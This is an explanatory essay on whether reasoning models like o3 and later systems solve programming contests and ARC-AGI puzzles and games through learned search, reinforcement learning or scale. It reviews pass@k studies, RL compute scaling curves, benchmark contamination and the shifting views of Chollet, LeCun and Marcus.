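OpenAI compared the two approaches directly in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 IOI, it had built o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra RL on programming and a procedure for selecting among candidate programs. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had also generated, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups, partly with the learned scoring function already mentioned. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to an early version of o3 without this selection procedure. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

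| System | How OpenAI chose the programs | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random (estimate) | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Grouping and ranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | The samples that used the most compute | 50 | 395.64 |

o3 did better with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000. On problems from the contest site CodeForces, o1-ioi was rated 1807 without its selection procedure and 2214 with it, while o3 reached 2724.

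o3 had learned to do part of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, tried every possibility and compared the outputs with those of its fast program. If they disagreed, it knew that something was wrong. This resembles Greenblatt's use of Python to test programs on ARC puzzles, except that Greenblatt wrote the loop that ran the tests, whereas o3 started them within its own chain of thought.

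The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned checking. o3 had much more RL training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not report results for o3 with the old selection procedure added. OpenAI also took 1,024 samples per problem from o3, the same number as in o3-preview's larger ARC run, and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. This selection method is crude, but it still operates outside the model. The results show that o3 did not need an elaborate search procedure to do very well at programming, though OpenAI still used a simple one.

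### Does RL find new solutions?

The account so far treats RL as a way to learn how to search. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. They compared base models with RL-trained versions by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success is

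1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). RL could raise the success rate per attempt to 50%, a large practical improvement, while raising pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. On problems held back from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, and pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. In a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

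The base models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the chains for the base model's 25 hardest solvable problems in one set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program must pass every test and guessing is nearly impossible. The evidence that RL narrows a model's range is less consistent. When the researchers compared six RL algorithms, three slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems.

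If this is right, RL shortens the search. The base model needs hundreds of samples and an answer key to find its rare successes, while the trained model often succeeds on the first attempt. This would matter a great deal on ARC, where the solver has no answer key for the test grid and a rare correct answer would almost never win a majority vote. The result also gives some support to Chollet's older view of LLMs as stores of existing programs. However, a base model that can write a valid solution to an unfamiliar problem, even rarely, is already combining steps in a way he thought LLMs could not.

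The most direct reply comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training usually takes about eight samples per problem. If even one is correct, p is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 100%, so more training on that problem can't raise it. But the training can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers its chances on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model could therefore be learning to solve new problems even when its overall pass@256 falls.

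They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. The model would learn nothing from such problems under the group-relative formula. A penalty for each failure, however, can push it away from approaches that don't work and towards ones it has rarely tried, which is closer to what people usually mean by search.

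Even so, 256 failures do not prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model solved only after a short period of RL, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 samples. It also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

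*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that making old skills more reliable can create new abilities. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 tries. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 tries. The base model could already do each step, but it was too unreliable to complete all 50 in any practical number of samples. On this account, a model can carry out a long search in one chain once it can check a result or return to an earlier idea without making another mistake.

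Most of these experiments used small models and far less training than OpenAI could afford. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a model with a trillion parameters and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. This suggests that RL first enabled the model to find new solutions and then made it find them more reliably. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same happened with o3, because they would need to sample from its base model, which OpenAI has not released.

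## What the disagreement means for arguments about scaling

People use the dispute over o3 to argue about scaling, the practice of making AI more capable by giving it more computation and data. If o3 solved the ARC puzzles through a new search mechanism, its score suggests that progress depends on new ideas. If it solved them because OpenAI did more of the same training, scaling may keep working.

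### Chollet's argument and the reply

Chollet's argument has five steps:

1. Between 2019 and 2024, developers scaled up LLMs about 10,000-fold.
2. Over those years, LLMs' scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed near zero, and GPT-4o still reached only 5%.
3. The o-series then scored far higher within a few months.
4. Scale had already failed to raise the scores, so a new idea must have caused the jump.
5. The new idea was search over chains of thought.

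The 2024 ARC contest seemed to support the second step. Shortly before the o3 result, ARC Prize (2024) reported that systems with access to the largest LLMs and 1,000 times the compute had made about as much progress as the small systems in its main contest, where the best score was 55.5%.

The reply starts from McAleese's statement that OpenAI got from o1 to o3 by scaling up RL. The o1 model was already a language model that wrote chains of thought, and more RL raised the score from 32% to 75.7%. On this view, OpenAI had found something new to scale, and o3 showed that scaling it worked.

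Each side has a good case for a different part of the rise in scores. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4o, which scored 5%, and o1, which scored 32%. Its staff say it mainly did more of what it was already doing between o1 and o3-preview. That second jump isn't clean evidence for scaling, though, because o3-preview had also trained on ARC puzzles and may have had a stronger base model.

The last step of Chollet's argument is the weakest. Even if the scores required a new idea, that idea could have been RL on chains of thought, which DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed can produce large gains without any outside search.

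### Pretraining, RL and test-time compute

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different uses of the word "scale". Chollet's 10,000-fold figure refers to pretraining, McAleese was writing about RL, and the expensive ARC run scaled up test-time compute.

The flat scores before o1 show that more pretraining did not, by itself, let LLMs solve ARC puzzles when they answered directly. But pretraining may still have been necessary. Suppose a small base model solves a certain kind of puzzle once in 10,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 20. Their scores of 0.01% and 5% would both look like failure. But if RL takes eight samples per puzzle, the small model will almost never get a reward, while the larger one will get at least one on about a third of the puzzles. RL could then greatly improve the larger model while teaching the small one almost nothing.

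Chollet now accepts that pretraining matters in a similar way. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write that reasoning systems can reliably automate a task, provided that the pretraining data covers the relevant knowledge and the task gives feedback that a program can verify.

For RL compute, o1 and o3 provide only two points, which is too few to draw a curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured the curve for open models in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

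pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1, it reaches 40% when C equals M. It reaches 50% when C is three times M, and only 56% when C is nine times M. The curve fitted early in training correctly predicted the results of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

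This evidence partly supports both sides. The gains from more RL compute are predictable, as supporters of scaling would hope, but they shrink as a model nears its performance ceiling. Some training recipes have higher ceilings than others, so a better recipe can improve a model beyond what more compute could achieve with the old one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how close o3 was to its ceiling.

On the ARC test, taking more samples raised o3-preview's score from 75.7% to 87.5% but used about 172 times as much compute. That is a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each of roughly 7.4 doublings. At the prices in ARC Prize's table, each extra puzzle solved cost roughly $38,000. The result looks better when measured by failures, which fell by about half. Longer chains of thought might have given different returns, but those typically level off too, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3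 Leaderboard*.

### Do ARC scores measure adaptation?

Chollet also assumes that a model with a low ARC score can't adapt to new problems. Bober-Irizar's finding that LLMs do worse on larger grids casts doubt on this, because a model could score near zero and still have some ability to work out new rules.

High scores can also mislead. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, gave the released o3 and other models 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked for the rule as well as the output grid. With grids in text form, the best models matched people's accuracy on the outputs, but their stated rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. Many of these rules relied on a surface feature that happened to fit, as the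 three-by-three block program could in the outline puzzle. With images, models often stated a good rule but failed to apply it. The results show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model has understood a puzzle, but they are imperfect evidence about how o3 got its answers, because a stated rule may not be the one the model used.

Familiarity with the test can also raise a model's score. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a high-effort version of Google's Gemini 3, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that Google's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that models can now "overfit" even a test with hidden puzzles if the public ones are similar enough. They could not say how much this raised the scores.

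Very small networks can also do well on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and scores 45%. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small network can be trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting, though on a different set of puzzles. These small networks can solve only ARC puzzles, so their results support Chollet's view that the puzzles don't require scale. They also make it harder to treat an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence.

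### Refinement loops and ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format, in early 2025. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had a new name, "refinement loop", for what the best systems had in common. Chollet and colleagues define it as a process that repeatedly uses feedback to make a program or model slightly better.

In the correction step he used in 2024, Greenblatt showed GPT-4o what its programs had produced and asked for better ones, which was already a loop of this kind. Some later systems repeat the cycle many times, and the rule can be written in Python or English.

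Chollet and colleagues apply the term much more widely than this. They include test-time training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights using a new puzzle's examples before the network answers. They also see refinement within a single chain of thought, and quote output from QwQ 32B, an open language model, that casts doubt on the model's own idea about a puzzle. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. They interpret the larger count as a longer program with more exploring and checking.

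This definition is broad enough that both accounts of o3 describe a refinement loop. It covers an outside evaluator that improves chains of thought as well as a model that had learned through RL to correct itself. The term captures something these systems share, but we can't use it to determine which of them o3 was.

Loops built around a model greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. The startup Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro that added 23 points at about 38 times the cost. In December 2025, Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2, though on the public puzzles (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest ended with a score of 91.25% on the private set.

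| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Type | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | Test-time training | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Single model | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's system | Outside loop | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's system | Outside loop | 75% (public set) | under $8 |
| Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | Contest system | 91.25% | not reported |

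Program search can solve some ARC puzzles even without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic system that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either had scored alone.

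The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that both older tests were effectively saturated by March 2026, largely because of such added software. On its own, this would favour Chollet, since the largest gains came from putting a language model inside a search.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

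ARC Prize uses two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026); Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026); and Faisal's article.

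| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The first system to score near the maximum used search outside the model. In July, Zeng and colleagues introduced Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues measured the Schema result themselves. They also reran the games with weaker results and kept the better scores, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the gap is far too large for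 that to explain.

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private games without a system like Schema. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning but doesn't generate alternative plans or score them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already described how keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations helped GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could be running some kind of search on its own servers, as people suspected with o3, but ARC Prize did not have to add its own.

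Extra search components don't always help, either. ARC Prize (2026) describes an open system from a mid-year round of the contest that could generate several candidate moves and have an "arbiter" score them, but its best run used neither feature.

The Astra results also complicate the idea that higher scores require paying for more test-time compute. In the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, and the full test cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and the test cost $26,098, probably because more thought before each move avoided wasted moves. With the adapter, which let the model keep its earlier work, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort at "none". Keeping earlier work therefore mattered more than the amount of new reasoning.

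Astra's play looks a lot like the program synthesis Chollet had recommended. It recorded each game's objects and rules in its own compact code. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it built search algorithms and planners for individual games, including a maze solver it later extended to handle moving guards. Here the language model writes the search and controls when to use it.

It is unclear how much of this came from scale. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment. ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra*, relying on Wikipedia, reports that an OpenAI vice president called the model "by far" the company's largest training run. If so, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% followed a big increase in the kind of scale that had seemed useless on ARC before 2024. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so this comparison can't isolate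 the effect of pretraining any better than the one between o1 and o3 could.

### Chollet and LeCun in 2026

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues ranked the invention and scaling of chain-of-thought reasoning alongside that of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. They also wrote, "We still need new ideas, such as methods to separate knowledge and reasoning." They thought machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction".

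In February, Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to last "about one year", according to a post quoted in intenex's Hacker News thread. He added that "numbers will go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it. GPT-6 Astra took about six months from the launch. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence.

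Chollet was right that larger LLMs answering directly would not solve ARC, and that systems would have to work out new procedures at test time. Later results have gone against his claim that this required a search outside the model, and against ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need far more trial and error than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

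The "science fiction" remark is also hard to defend after a year in which, as Faisal notes, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. ARC Prize responds that such systems excel once someone has stated a problem formally. It plans to test invention in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. Testing invention is reasonable, but this objection is narrower than the one Chollet started with.

Yann LeCun has changed his view less. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI and considers LLMs a dead end. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Astra's notes on the games make such predictions in written symbols, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model can't build a world model. The notes also undercut LeCun's 2025 claim that chain of thought doesn't produce real reasoning.

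Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on scale, draws a different lesson from the same notes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds symbolic world models, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. Astra supports the view that such models are useful. But if OpenAI got a language model to write them by training it on a larger scale, that also supports scaling.

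LeCun's best remaining argument is that the games are much simpler than the physical world. ARC Prize points out that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, and says it is "not claiming" that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Performance on ordinary work is also less impressive than the game scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This is a reason not to equate success on ARC-AGI-3 with general competence, but it doesn't show that LeCun's kind of world model would do better.
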